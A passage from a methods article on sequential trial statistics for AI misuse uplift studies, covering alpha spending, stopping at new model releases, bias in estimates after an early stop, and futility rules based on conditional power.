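$$\alpha_{P}(t)=\alpha\,\ln\!\left[1+(e-1)\,t\right]$$

$$\alpha_{L}(t)=\alpha\,t$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 when alpha is 0.05. The first function gives boundaries close to O'Brien-Fleming, the second gives boundaries close to Pocock, and the third spends alpha at a constant rate. For a one-sided alpha of 0.05, the three functions allow the following totals.

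| Information fraction | O'Brien-Fleming type | Pocock type | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.0179 | 0.0125 |
| 0.50 | 0.0056 | 0.0310 | 0.0250 |
| 0.75 | 0.0236 | 0.0414 | 0.0375 |
| 1.00 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

The researchers calculate the boundary one look at a time. They choose $c_1$ so that a trial with no uplift has probability $\alpha(t_1)$ of reaching it at the first look. At the second look they can spend the increase, $\alpha(t_2)-\alpha(t_1)$. They choose $c_2$ so that a trial with no uplift has probability $\alpha(t_2)-\alpha(t_1)$ of staying below $c_1$ at the first look and then reaching $c_2$ at the second. Each later look works the same way. After the first look, the calculation requires numerical integration over the joint distribution of the test statistics, which standard software does quickly.

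Anyone who copies values from a published example needs to check whether the test was one-sided. *Sequential Analysis* gives a two-look O'Brien-Fleming-type design that has spent 0.0031 by the halfway point, because it splits its 5% between the two directions before applying the spending function. Applying the function to the full 5% would give 0.0056.

### Looks at unplanned times

Each critical value depends only on the spending function and the looks taken so far, so the researchers do not need to know how many more looks there will be or when they will happen. They must choose the function before they monitor any data, because a team that could switch functions after seeing the results would have an extra chance of finding a boundary it had crossed.

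This flexibility is useful when models change on a developer's schedule. Suppose a trial plans to enrol 76 people per arm and look at the data after 38 per arm have finished. When 30 per arm have finished, a developer announces a new model, and the sponsor wants to know immediately whether there is clear evidence about the old one. The information fraction is 30/76, or 0.39. The O'Brien-Fleming-type function allows an alpha of 0.0018 at that point, so the critical value is 2.91 instead of the 2.54 that would have applied at the planned look. The remaining alpha is available for later looks.

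A delayed look works the same way. In an example from *Sequential Analysis*, a two-sided trial with Pocock-type spending has its first look scheduled after 66 of 198 people, but logistical problems delay it until 76. The significance level rises from 0.0226 to 0.0253 at that look and falls from 0.0217 to 0.0204 at the second, while the overall significance level stays at 5%.

The guarantee holds only if the timing of the looks does not depend on the results. A team breaks this condition if it schedules an extra look because z is nearing the boundary. How much this inflates alpha depends on the spending function. DeMets and Lan report that with Pocock-type or O'Brien-Fleming-type spending, a committee could more than double the frequency of its looks in response to a strong trend and barely change the overall alpha. They also describe a worst-case search by Proschan and colleagues, who found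 that deliberate abuse of a spending function could double alpha. With the most common functions, though, even deliberate abuse inflated alpha no more than could reasonably happen by accident.

A look triggered by a release date usually meets the condition easily. If one company launches a model while a university is testing another company's model, the launch date does not depend on how the university's participants are doing. Weekly monitoring "to see how it is going" is riskier. A team that wants to check after every participant would do better with a test designed to remain valid at every look.

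### A two-look version of the Active Site trial

If Hong and colleagues had kept their planning rates of 18.8% and 40.4% but run two successive cohorts of 38 people per arm, looking at the results in between, they would have enrolled at most 76 people per arm, almost exactly the size of the real trial.

The table compares three versions of this trial, all with a one-sided alpha of 0.05. The calculations use the normal approximation and the pooled success rate of the two arms.

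| | One look | O'Brien-Fleming type | Pocock type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha spent halfway | none | 0.0056 | 0.0310 |
| Critical z at 38 per arm | none | 2.538 | 1.866 |
| Critical z at 76 per arm | 1.645 | 1.662 | 1.885 |
| Successes needed with models, if 7 of 38 controls succeed | none | 18 | 15 |
| Successes needed with models, if 14 of 76 controls succeed | 23 | 23 | 25 |
| Chance of stopping halfway at the planned rates | none | 31% | 58% |
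| Power with at most 152 people | 90% | 90% | 87% |
| Expected number of people at the planned rates | 152 | 128 | 108 |

Seven successes among 38 controls is 18.4%, close to the planned rate. To stop on the O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary, the arm with models would then need 18 successes, or 47%. Hong and colleagues expected 40.4%, so the trial would stop halfway only if the models helped more than expected or chance produced extra successes. The Pocock-type boundary needs 15 successes (39%), about the rate in the plan.

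The expected number of people is an average over many hypothetical trials in which the planning rates are true. With O'Brien-Fleming-type spending, 31% of trials stop after 76 people and the rest continue to 152, for an average of 128. No single trial enrols 128 people, and a sponsor has to budget for 152 even if it hopes to spend less.

The interim look in the O'Brien-Fleming version reduces power by only a fraction of a percentage point. The final critical value rises from 1.645 to 1.662, but the number of successes required at the end is still 23. The Pocock version loses about three points of power. To get back to 90%, it would need up to 84 people per arm (168 in total), with an expected total of 116. *Sequential Analysis* shows the same pattern in a two-sided example with a numerical outcome, where a trial with one analysis needs 172 people. O'Brien-Fleming-type spending keeps the maximum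 at 172 and lowers the expected number to 149. Pocock-type spending raises the maximum to 190 but lowers the expected number to 132.

All of these savings depend on the model giving uplift. If it gives none, fewer than 1% of trials stop early with the O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary, and about 3% with the Pocock-type boundary. Only a separate futility rule would stop the rest early.

This would have happened at Active Site. At the completion rates Hong and colleagues observed, a half-size cohort would have produced two or three successes in each arm, far from either stopping boundary. Alpha spending would have protected the trial from a false positive, but the team would not have learned anything sooner.

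### Exact boundaries for small counts

The figure of 18 successes depends on how the researchers estimate the standard error. If they pool the success rates of the two arms, 17 successes against 7 give a z of 2.47, just below the boundary of 2.538. If they estimate each arm's variance separately, as the sample-size formula does, z is 2.57 and the trial stops. Both are textbook methods, and in a large trial they would almost always lead to the same decision.

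The normal distribution is continuous, but success counts are whole numbers. One more success moves z by about 0.2 in this example, so a trial cannot spend exactly 0.0056 of alpha. The normal approximation gets worse as successes become rarer. If four people with models succeed and no control participants do, the pooled z is 2.05, which crosses the Pocock-type boundary of 1.866. But if four successes fall at random among 76 people, the chance that all of them land in the arm with models is 5.8%, nearly twice the 3.1% that the boundary allows.

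That second calculation is Fisher's exact test, which takes the total number of successes as fixed and counts the ways they could have been split between the arms. Hong and colleagues substituted it for their preregistered z-test. The table shows how the choice between the two tests would affect the first look of the two-cohort trial. Each entry is the number of successes out of 38 that the arm with models would need for the trial to stop.

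| Control successes (of 38) | O'Brien-Fleming type, normal | O'Brien-Fleming type, Fisher | Pocock type, normal | Pocock type, Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 13 | 9 | 11 |
| 7 | 18 | 19 | 15 | 16 |

With the normal approximation, the true false positive rate can be below or above the intended one, depending on how often people succeed, which nobody knows in advance. If 5% of people in both arms succeed, the Pocock-type boundary based on this approximation has a 2.0% chance of a false positive at the first look, well below the intended 3.1%. The O'Brien-Fleming type has a 0.16% chance, against an intended 0.56%. Most of its alpha for that look goes unused because crossing the boundary requires a combination of counts that hardly ever occurs. If 18.8% of people in both arms succeed, the chances are 3.3% for the Pocock type, slightly above the intended rate,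 and 0.48% for the O'Brien-Fleming type.

Fisher's test never exceeds its error limit, but it tends to be cautious, and a trial with few successes already has little power. An exact binomial boundary loses less power. The researchers assume a common success rate for both arms and calculate the probability of every possible pair of counts at the first look. With 38 people per arm, there are 39 × 39, or 1,521, pairs. They add up the probabilities of the pairs that would stop the trial, combine the remaining pairs with every possible result from the second cohort, and add up the probabilities of the combinations that cross the final boundary. They repeat this for the whole range of success rates and adjust the thresholds until the highest error rate is no more than alpha. Armitage and colleagues used this kind of direct calculation for binomial data in 1969, and a laptop can now do it in seconds.

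Spending functions are easy to use with exact boundaries. At each look, the researchers choose the lowest threshold that keeps the total error within the allowance. Because the counts are whole numbers, some of the allowance is usually left over, and the researchers can add it to the allowance for the next look.

An uplift team should specify an exact method in its protocol even if it expects plenty of successes. Active Site, for example, planned for about 14 completions in the control arm and got 5. In a trial with one analysis, the team could change the test before unblinding without much harm, but in a sequential trial it might discover the shortfall only after using a poor boundary to decide whether to continue.

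### When a new release ends the trial

A new model release can end a trial as well as prompt an early look at the data. The sponsor may decide that the tested model no longer matters enough to justify more laboratory time, or the provider may withdraw it. The trial then has fewer participants than planned, whether or not its results have crossed a stopping boundary.

Suppose a trial with the same plan enrols people a few at a time, and the result at the first look, after 38 people per arm, does not cross the O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary. A new model comes out when 57 people per arm have known outcomes, and the team ends the trial. Participants still partway through their tasks complicate the analysis but don't affect the logic.

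The team could treat this as another interim look at an information fraction of 0.75. The spending function allows a cumulative alpha of 0.0236 by then, so the critical value is about 2.02. If 11 of the 57 controls succeeded, the arm with models would need 21 successes. But the function reserves the remaining 0.0264 for a final look that will never happen, so the trial would leave more than half of its alpha unused.

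The better approach is to treat the analysis as the final one. The trial used 0.0056 of its alpha at the first look and may now spend the remaining 0.0444. The trial ended with 57 people per arm, so the first look contained 38/57 of the final information, and the correlation between the two statistics is $\sqrt{38/57}$, or 0.82. The critical value is then about 1.65, and 19 successes are enough. At the planned rates, this raises power from about 70% to 82%, still below the planned 90% because a quarter of the sample is missing.

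*Sequential Analysis* uses the same method for a trial that ends up with more people than planned. In its example, a team that planned for 198 people and ended up with 206 recalculates the information fractions, leaves the alpha already spent unchanged, and spends the rest at the last look. The final significance level falls only from 0.0216 to 0.0208.

A trial stopped early because of outside information, such as a new model release, can still have a final analysis that uses the remaining alpha, as long as the results played no part in the decision to stop. DeMets and Lan appear to take a stricter view, noting that researchers cannot claim significance when outside information stops a trial before it reaches a boundary. This is right for a trial that has not crossed the boundary in force when it stops. If z is 1.4, for example, the result is not significant, even if a new release caused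 the stop.

Stopping a trial because a new model has come out leaves the false-positive rate unchanged only if the decision doesn't depend on the results so far. For example, a team might plan a single analysis but see its results when three-quarters of the data are in, just after a new model is released. If z is above 1.645, the team declares the tested model obsolete, stops and reports a significant result. If not, it decides that the tested model is still interesting and continues to the planned end. This gives the team two chances to find a significant result and raises its false-positive rate from 5% to about 7%. It can happen without dishonesty, because new models come out so often that a team could nearly always find a release to justify stopping, and it is easier to believe that a trial has become irrelevant when its results are already good.

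Medical guidance doesn't cover this case directly. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft of another ICH guideline, doesn't cover design changes based entirely on information from outside the trial, but its advice on who may see interim results is still relevant. It recommends that an independent committee review any results that identify the arms, and that participants, investigators and the sponsor not see them. It describes this as especially important in open-label trials, where people know which treatment they are receiving. Uplift studies like Active Site's are all open-label, because participants know whether they have a chatbot.

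The Active Site trial already had most of what such a rule would need. Only two coordinators who handled samples knew which arm each participant was in, and they took no part in assessing or analysing the outcomes. Staff mixed samples from both arms before testing them. Such a team could see how many people had succeeded overall without knowing which arm was ahead, so it could end the trial on a release date without being influenced by the comparison.

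It would also help to define the stopping trigger precisely in the protocol, because "we will stop if the model becomes outdated" leaves too much room for judgement. Researchers could specify which developers' releases count, the minimum improvement on a public benchmark, and how many days after the release data collection will end. If the estimand is the snapshot effect and the provider keeps the old version available, they could just as well specify that no release will end the trial.

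Developers that test their own models face a harder problem, because the trial's interim results may influence when they release the next model. A company might delay the successor to strengthen its safeguards if early results suggest that the current model gives novices substantial uplift, or release it sooner if they suggest little. If the trial stops when the successor is released, the stopping time would then depend on the trial's own results, even if the research team had never seen them. To use the remaining alpha safely, the company would have to keep the interim results from everyone who influences the release date or, before the trial began, set a calendar date for the last look.

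## Stopping early for clear uplift

A trial can also end early because of its own results, when z reaches the upper stopping boundary. The researchers can then conclude, with a false-positive rate of at most alpha, that the model helped the people in the trial with the task they attempted. Even a large observed difference would not show that the true uplift was large.

Suppose the two-cohort version of the Active Site trial reaches the O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary at its halfway look and stops, with 18 successes among 38 people with models and 7 among 38 controls. The observed uplift is 29 percentage points, but the lower confidence limit, adjusted for the interim look, is about 3 points. A developer might well strengthen a model's safeguards if the uplift were 29 points but not if it were 3.

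### Uplift above a level that matters

The 3-point limit comes from a repeated confidence interval, one of several methods that Robertson, Burnett and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs II*, compare. It replaces the usual multiplier of the standard error with the critical value for that look. If $\hat\Delta_k$ is the estimated uplift at look $k$ and $c_k$ is the critical value, the lower limit is

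$$L_k=\hat\Delta_k-c_k\,\mathrm{SE}_k.$$

In the example, the standard error is 10.3 points and the critical value is 2.538. With the ordinary one-sided 95% critical value of 1.645, the limit would be 12 points.

To show that uplift exceeds some level $\delta$, called the margin, researchers have to change the null hypothesis from "no uplift" to "uplift of at most $\delta$". The test statistic becomes

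$$Z_k(\delta)=\frac{\hat\Delta_k-\delta}{\mathrm{SE}_k}.$$

The critical values stay the same because, when the true uplift is exactly $\delta$, this statistic behaves across looks as the ordinary z does when there is no uplift. On the ordinary z scale, the boundary rises by $\delta/\mathrm{SE}_k$. With a 10-point margin, it rises from about 2.5 to 3.5 at the halfway look and from about 1.7 to 3.1 at the end.

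The table applies this to the two-cohort trial. It uses a separate variance estimate for each arm because the new null hypothesis doesn't imply equal success rates. The last column gives the size a trial with a single analysis would need for 90% power at the planned rates of 18.8% and 40.4%.

| Margin | Successes needed halfway, if 7 of 38 controls succeed | Successes needed at the end, if 14 of 76 controls succeed | People per arm for 90% power |
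|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 17 | 23 | 73 |
| 5 points | 19 | 27 | 123 |
| 10 points | 21 | 31 | 251 |
| 15 points | 23 | 35 | 774 |

The required sample grows quickly because the formula now divides by the square of the distance between the expected uplift and the margin. Hong and colleagues planned for an uplift of 21.6 points, so a 10-point margin leaves only 11.6 points to detect. With 76 people per arm, the trial would have only about an even chance of clearing that margin, even if the true uplift were 21.6 points.

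Researchers must choose the margin before the trial, and they cannot derive it statistically. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) argues that the definition of uplift should follow from an explicit threat model, which describes an attacker's skills, motives and resources. An increase of 10 percentage points multiplies the success rate by about 1.5 if the control rate is 18.8%, as planned, but by 2.5 if it is 6.6%, as Hong and colleagues observed. If the control rate is uncertain, a team may therefore prefer to set the margin as a ratio.

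A team can test both for any uplift and for uplift above a margin. Repeated confidence limits are valid at all the looks together, with a total error of at most alpha, so researchers can compare the same lower limit with zero and with 10 points without increasing that error. After ruling out zero, they can still enrol the second cohort to find out whether the uplift is large enough to matter, since control participants in an uplift study lose nothing if it continues.

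### Why estimates run high after an early stop

A trial is more likely to cross the stopping boundary when chance has inflated its results. With 7 successes among 38 controls, the smallest difference that crosses the halfway boundary in the pooled test is 29 points. If the true uplift is the planned 21.6 points, a trial with that control result can stop halfway only if it overestimates the uplift.

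The next table gives the average estimates when the true uplift is 21.6 points, using the normal approximation.

| | O'Brien-Fleming type | Pocock type |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping halfway | 31% | 58% |
| Average estimate if the trial stops halfway | 33 points | 28 points |
| Average estimate if the trial continues to the end | 19 points | 17 points |
| Average over all trials | 23 points | 24 points |

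Trials that continue underestimate the uplift because those with the luckiest first cohorts have already stopped. This partly cancels the overestimate from trials that stop early, so the average over all trials is only about two points too high. Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues (2022) describe the same pattern in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* and note that the overestimate tends to be larger the earlier a trial stops. The overestimate also affects any secondary outcome correlated with the primary one. If a team stops because many people with access to models completed all the tasks, its estimates for the individual tasks will probably be too high as well.

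Ending a trial because a new model is released does not inflate the estimated uplift, provided the results played no part in the decision. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guide to the standard checklist for trial reports, distinguishes between stopping because of the results and stopping for unrelated reasons. It asks researchers to report why a trial stopped and who decided. Readers of an uplift study would then know whether to expect an inflated estimate.

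### How large the exaggeration is in practice

Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010) made the best-known attempt to measure the exaggeration in real trials, in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*. They compared 91 medical trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same 63 questions and had not stopped early. Reviewers matched the trials without seeing their results. For each question, the team divided the relative risk in the trials that stopped early by the relative risk in the others. Relative risk is the risk of the outcome with treatment divided by the risk without it, so a ratio below 1 means the trials that stopped early found more benefit.

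The average ratio was 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.77. If the other trials found a 20% reduction in risk, those that stopped early would typically have found a reduction of about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the trials that had not stopped early showed no significant benefit when pooled.

The number of outcome events made the most difference. The ratio was 0.37 for trials that stopped with fewer than 200 events, 0.65 for those with 200 to 500, and 0.88 for those with more than 500. After Bassler and colleagues adjusted for the number of events, having a formal stopping rule made no significant difference. The two-cohort trial in the example would stop after only 25 successes.

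Several statisticians objected that the comparison was biased. In *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, a set of letters to the journal, Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010) pointed out that each trial's results had determined which group it was in. They compared this to moving patients who did well into the treatment group after a trial ended, and then finding that the treatment worked. In another of the letters, Goodman, Berry and Wittes argued that bias is a property of a procedure, so the term doesn't apply to a subset of trials chosen by their results. They said that stopping rules cause negligible bias when averaged over all trials, and that leaving out the trials that stopped early would distort the evidence.

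The example supports part of this objection. Even without interim looks, the 31% of full-size trials with the highest estimates would average about 30 points, close to the 33 points for trials that stop halfway. Most of the exaggeration therefore comes from selecting large results, and the smaller sample adds only about three points. Freidlin and Korn (2009) simulated a similar comparison in *Stopping clinical trials early for benefit* and found that stopping with at least half the information had a negligible effect on estimates in adequately powered trials.

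Bassler and colleagues replied that they had also compared the trials that stopped early with all the trials pooled, including those that stopped early, and the ratio was still 0.85. They accepted that neither comparison was perfect. The true figure may lie between the two, but it would reflect publication bias and poorly followed stopping rules as well as the effect of stopping early.

In the exchange, Goodman and colleagues conceded that although averaging several trials corrects an implausibly large result, researchers with a single trial need to shrink its estimate. This is the exchange's most relevant point for uplift studies because most models get at most one, so readers usually have no other trials of the same model to include in an average.

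*Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early* (Liu and Garrison, 2022) reports a simulation of a million trials, assuming that half of new drugs have no effect and most of the rest have a modest one. In the trials that stopped early, the true reduction in risk was about two thirds of the observed reduction, which gives a sense of how much shrinkage a single trial might need. The treatment was harmful in fewer than 1% of these trials. Crossing a stopping boundary was therefore good evidence that a drug worked, but poor evidence of how well it worked. A trial needed about 250 events to keep the typical overestimate of risk reduction below 5 percentage points, whether or not it stopped early.

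An overestimate of misuse risk makes developers more cautious, but it can also distort the next comparison. If the first trial stops early and reports an uplift of 33 points, and a later trial measures 22 points for a newer model, people may think the risk has fallen when the two models are equally helpful.

### Correcting the interval and the estimate

Researchers can widen the confidence interval, correct the estimate, or both. Robertson, Burnett and colleagues simulated a two-stage trial based on a study of cannabis extract for muscle stiffness in multiple sclerosis. With assumed success rates of 16% and 29%, the trial had a 31% chance of stopping at its interim analysis, after 198 of 277 participants. The ordinary 95% interval contained the true effect in 94.5% of all simulated trials, but in only 90.7% of those that stopped early.

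The repeated interval contained the true effect in 99.5% of the trials that stopped early, but it was about 50% wider than the ordinary interval. The restricted exact conditional interval contained the true effect in 97.0% of those trials and was only about 8% wider than the ordinary interval. It accounts for the early stop and excludes any effect so small that stopping early would have been very unlikely. The repeated interval, however, always agrees with the stopping decision, and a margin test needs only its lower limit.

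To correct the estimate, researchers start with a formula for its average bias, which depends on the unknown true uplift. They then find the uplift that equals the observed result when its bias is added. In the example, this lowers the estimate from 29 points to about 27. The correction is small because the formula averages over trials that stop early and trials that continue.

Researchers can instead correct for the bias among trials that stopped, but the corrected estimate is unstable when a trial has only just crossed the boundary. With 18 successes against 7, the corrected uplift is about −5 points if each arm's variance is estimated separately and −42 points if the arms are pooled. Neither figure sensibly summarises a trial that has just found a benefit. Robertson, Burnett and colleagues cite earlier advice against using the unrestricted conditional intervals in this situation, for a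 similar reason.

Shrinking the estimate towards an earlier prediction is more stable. The experts and forecasters in the Active Site survey expected an uplift of 15 points. If a team used that as the mean of a prior with a standard deviation of 10 points and combined it with the trial's estimate of 29 points, the result would be about 22 points. The result depends on the prior, so the team should choose the prior before the trial and show how other choices would change the result.

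Few medical researchers correct for the bias that stopping early introduces. Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues cite a review of trials in leading journals, in which only 3 of the 46 group-sequential trials that had stopped early used any form of bias correction. An uplift team could do better with little extra work by naming its correction method in the protocol and publishing both the uncorrected and corrected estimates.

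### Which findings outlive a model

A lower limit on uplift can remain useful after the tested model is superseded. The case for this is an inference that none of the uplift studies described so far has tested. It has three premises:

- The newer model is at least as capable at the task.
- Its safeguards are no stricter.
- People are no worse at using it.

If all three hold, the newer model's uplift $\Delta(m_1)$ is at least as large as the tested model's uplift $\Delta(m_0)$. A positive trial shows that $\Delta(m_0)$ is above some limit $L$, so

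$$\Delta(m_1)\ \ge\ \Delta(m_0)\ \ge\ L.$$

A null result can at best show that $\Delta(m_0)$ is below some upper limit $U$, and $\Delta(m_1)$ may still be above it. By the same reasoning, a null result also applies to weaker models with equally strict safeguards, but regulators seldom worry about those.

Only the lower limit carries over to the next model. In the example, a regulator could assume that the next model provides an uplift of at least 3 points, but not that the uplift is at most 29.

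Leading models usually become more capable with each release, but a model that scores higher on benchmarks could still help a novice less if its interface or style of answering gets in the way. Romero-Severson and colleagues first tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and voice. Participants found it distracting, and it often told them to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The team switched to the o1 model, which seemed to solve these problems, but some participants said that its long answers slowed them down. Researchers can partly check whether a newer model has such problems by giving it questions from the old trial.

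The argument is weakest on safeguards, because a successor may refuse more often. Suppose a trial establishes an uplift of at least 10 points, and a more capable successor would provide 25 points if it never refused. If the successor refuses 60% of users, and those users do no better than controls, its average uplift is 10 points. If it refuses more than 60%, the trial's lower limit no longer holds for the successor.

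It may still hold for the models an attacker can obtain. A person whom the successor refuses can return to the older model if it remains available, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it. Releasing a stricter model therefore doesn't by itself reduce the uplift from the best model a person can obtain. Trials that run without safety classifiers, as Active Site's did, avoid part of the problem, but they cannot show how much uplift the protected product gives.

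People will probably get better at using AI. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI might show little uplift at first but could succeed after six months of learning to use it. The premise is less certain for a trial that trains its participants. Everyone in Active Site's trial took a course in using language models, and an untrained member of the public might do worse than they did, even with a newer model.

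The argument also assumes that people without the model do no better than before. Suppose an older model raises success from 20% to 40%. Ordinary search then improves, so that 35% succeed without a chatbot and 45% succeed with the newest one. Measured uplift has halved to 10 points, although more people succeed in both arms. An expert in the interview study called this kind of drift a "boiling frog" problem. Reporting the success rate in each arm as well as the difference would reveal the drift.

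If researchers test ten models that provide no uplift, each in a separate trial with an alpha of 0.05, there is a 40% chance that at least one trial will show uplift. Regulators might then apply that false positive to every later model. This weakens the argument for the Pocock boundary, because that argument assumes results lose their value quickly. If people will rely on a positive finding for years, it is worth using an O'Brien-Fleming boundary, which requires stronger evidence to stop early.

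### Rich data instead of a single answer

Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that uplift studies should test hypotheses at all. In their pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day bacterial protein-expression task. Five had o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with o1 and one without it completed the task on the first attempt. If o1 made no difference, a split at least this favorable to it would occur about 26% of the time, by Fisher's exact test.

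After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without it. Testing confirmed the intended protein for three people with the model and two without it. Laboratory experts had helped participants who got stuck, so the rates do not measure what novices could do alone.

The team concludes that a formal test is not worthwhile because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They argue that regulators and designers do not currently face a "go/no-go" decision that needs a single clear answer. They propose that a study instead divide the task into segments that everyone attempts, even after failing an earlier one, and record the number and type of mistakes in each. Observers' notes on how people use the model would count as much as the success rates.

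This is a good argument against a trial that records only one outcome, but not against stopping rules. A team can base its stopping rule on one outcome and record as many others as it likes. Hong and colleagues had a single primary outcome and still tracked 22 intermediate steps. Some decisions also need a yes or no answer. Paskov and colleagues note that leading developers have committed to risk thresholds based on evaluations, and a developer has to decide whether its model has crossed one.

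Stopping early reduces the detail a team can collect. With fewer participants, the team sees fewer rare mistakes, and its estimates for the separate steps may also be inflated. If everyone starts together, stopping halfway through the sessions could leave almost no data on the later steps. A team can avoid this by enrolling people in cohorts and letting everyone who has started finish every segment, even after the result crosses the stopping boundary.

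The detailed records also help researchers decide whether a positive finding applies to a newer model. If most of the uplift came from one step, they can check whether the newer model still helps with that step or now refuses to. If the trial had recorded only final success, they would not know which step to check.

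## Stopping early for futility

A rule that stops a trial early when uplift is clear does little to shorten a trial of a model that gives no uplift. To end such a trial early, the protocol also needs a futility rule, which stops the trial once success has become unlikely. According to *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, a good futility rule is likely to stop a trial when there is no effect and unlikely to stop it when there is one.

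Suppose that in the two-cohort version of the Active Site trial, 2 of the first 38 people with models and 3 of the first 38 controls complete the core tasks. These counts are close to what we would expect from Hong and colleagues' final rates with half as many participants. The team has to decide whether to enrol the second cohort.

### Conditional power

Conditional power is the probability of a positive final result, given the data so far and an assumed true effect. To calculate it, researchers need a scale on which old and new evidence add up. Ortega-Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, use the B-value, which is the z-statistic multiplied by the square root of the information fraction:

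$$B(t)=\sqrt{t}\,Z(t)$$

At the end of the trial, $t=1$ and the B-value equals the final z. The increase still to come, $B(1)-B(t)$, depends only on new participants. It has a mean of $\theta(1-t)$ and a variance of $1-t$, where $\theta$, called the drift, is the average final z under the assumed effect. If the B-value is now $b$ and the final critical value is $c$, conditional power is

$$CP=\Phi\!\left(\frac{b+\theta(1-t)-c}{\sqrt{1-t}}\right).$$

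In the example, $t$ is 0.5, z is −0.46 and $b$ is −0.33. The final critical value is 1.645, so the second cohort would have to add 1.97 to $b$. If the planned effect is real, the drift is 2.93 and the second cohort adds 1.46 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.71. Conditional power is therefore 24%.

Researchers can instead assume that the current trend will continue. The drift is then $b/t$, or −0.65, and conditional power falls to 0.06%. A team that stops when conditional power is below 20%, a common threshold, would enrol the second cohort under the first assumption but end the trial under this one.

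### Planned effect or current trend

Ortega-Villa and colleagues recommend using the planned effect for the main calculation, because the current trend is highly variable early in a trial. Their cautionary example is LUME-Lung 2, a trial of the cancer drug nintedanib. After 346 of the 713 planned events, conditional power under the current trend was 10%, below the 20% threshold, and the monitoring board recommended ending enrolment. Under the planned effect, conditional power would have been 62%. More than a year later, researchers analysed the completed data and found a statistically significant benefit (p = 0.0435).

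Chance could explain the reversal, but so could a change in who assessed disease progression. The interim analysis used the investigators' assessments, and the final analysis used those of central reviewers.

*A retrospective analysis of conditional power assumptions in clinical trials* is more favourable to assuming that the current trend will continue. When a treatment had little or no effect, conditional power calculated this way signalled futility sooner, sometimes after 20–30% of the trial. But it fluctuated widely before the 20% point in trials where the treatment worked as planned.

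Neither assumption is believable in the uplift example. The planned effect implies a 40.4% success rate with models, so about 15 of the next 38 people with models would succeed, although only 2 of the first 38 did. If that rate were correct, the chance of two or fewer successes in the first cohort would be about one in a million. The current trend implies that models slightly reduce people's chance of success, but it is based on a difference of one success.

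A more realistic assumption keeps the planned ratio of success rates between the arms but lowers both rates. If 6.6% of controls succeed and models multiply that rate by 2.15, the ratio Hong and colleagues planned for, conditional power is about 7%, so the trial would probably fail even if the models more than doubled the completion rate.

### Predictive power and beta spending

Predictive power avoids choosing a single effect. Researchers start with a prior distribution for the effect, update it with the interim data, and average conditional power over the result. With a flat prior, which treats all effects as equally likely at the start, the average is

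$$PP=\Phi\!\left(\frac{b-ct}{\sqrt{t(1-t)}}\right).$$

This gives 1.1% in the example. If the team uses the forecasters' expected uplift of 15 points as the prior mean, with a standard deviation of 10 points, predictive power is about 3%. *Power Calculations for Replication Studies* (2020) recommends predictive over conditional methods for repeating earlier experiments, because conditional power ignores the uncertainty in the original estimate. Uplift researchers face a similar problem because they often plan from small pilots.

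Reverse conditional power is the probability that a trial that only just succeeded would have had interim results this poor. It has the same formula as predictive power with a flat prior, so it is also 1.1% here. Ortega-Villa and colleagues suggest a threshold of 2.5%, which loses very little power in their calculations.

Beta spending is the counterpart of alpha spending, with a function that determines how much of beta, the allowed chance of missing the planned effect, the trial may use by each look. One popular family is

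$$\beta^*(t)=\beta\,\frac{1-e^{-\gamma t}}{1-e^{-\gamma}}.$$

A lower $\gamma$ makes early stopping harder. At each look, the researchers set the boundary so that, if the planned effect is real, the total chance of having wrongly stopped by then is $\beta^*(t)$. With a beta of 10% and a $\gamma$ of −4, the example trial would allow a 1.2% chance of wrongly stopping by halfway, and would stop there if z were below about −0.2. With a $\gamma$ of 2, it would allow a 7.3% chance and stop if z were below about 0.6. The trial needs more participants to keep its planned power, which raises the boundaries slightly. For a trial with four looks and 85% power, Ortega-Villa and colleagues found that a $\gamma$ of 2 required about 34% more participants than a $\gamma$ of −4.

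The table applies these rules to the same interim result.

| Rule | Result in the example | Stop if below | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional power, planned effect | 24% | 20% | Continue |
| Conditional power, current trend | 0.06% | 20% | Stop |
| Predictive power, flat prior | 1.1% | 20% | Stop |
| Predictive power, forecasters' prior | 3% | 20% | Stop |
| Reverse conditional power | 1.1% | 2.5% | Stop |
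| Beta spending, γ = −4 | z = −0.46 | z = −0.2 | Stop |

*Power Calculations for Replication Studies* mentions that some clinical trials use a threshold of 30%. The one trial that continues would also stop at that threshold.

### Five successes are not enough

One or two more successes can change these figures greatly. In the next table, the 38 controls always have 3 successes, while the number of successes among people with models varies.

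| Successes with models | Conditional power, planned effect | Conditional power, current trend | Predictive power, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 0.06% | 1% |
| 3 | 40% | 1% | 5% |
| 4 | 56% | 6% | 14% |
| 5 | 69% | 20% | 28% |

The normal approximation is also poor with so few successes. Adding up the probabilities, at the planned rates, of every second cohort that would lead to a significant result gives a conditional power of 45%, not 24%. The approximation exaggerates the importance of being one success behind and overstates the final lead that the arm with models needs. If the final analysis uses Fisher's exact test, as Hong and colleagues' did, conditional power is about a third. With a threshold of 30%, the team would therefore stop if it used the approximation but continue if it used the exact calculation.

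A protocol should therefore specify not only the threshold but also the final test, the assumed effect and the method of calculation. It could also require a minimum number of successes in the two arms combined before any futility rule applies. If the trial has fewer successes than that, the team should first ask whether the task is too hard.

### What each rule costs in power

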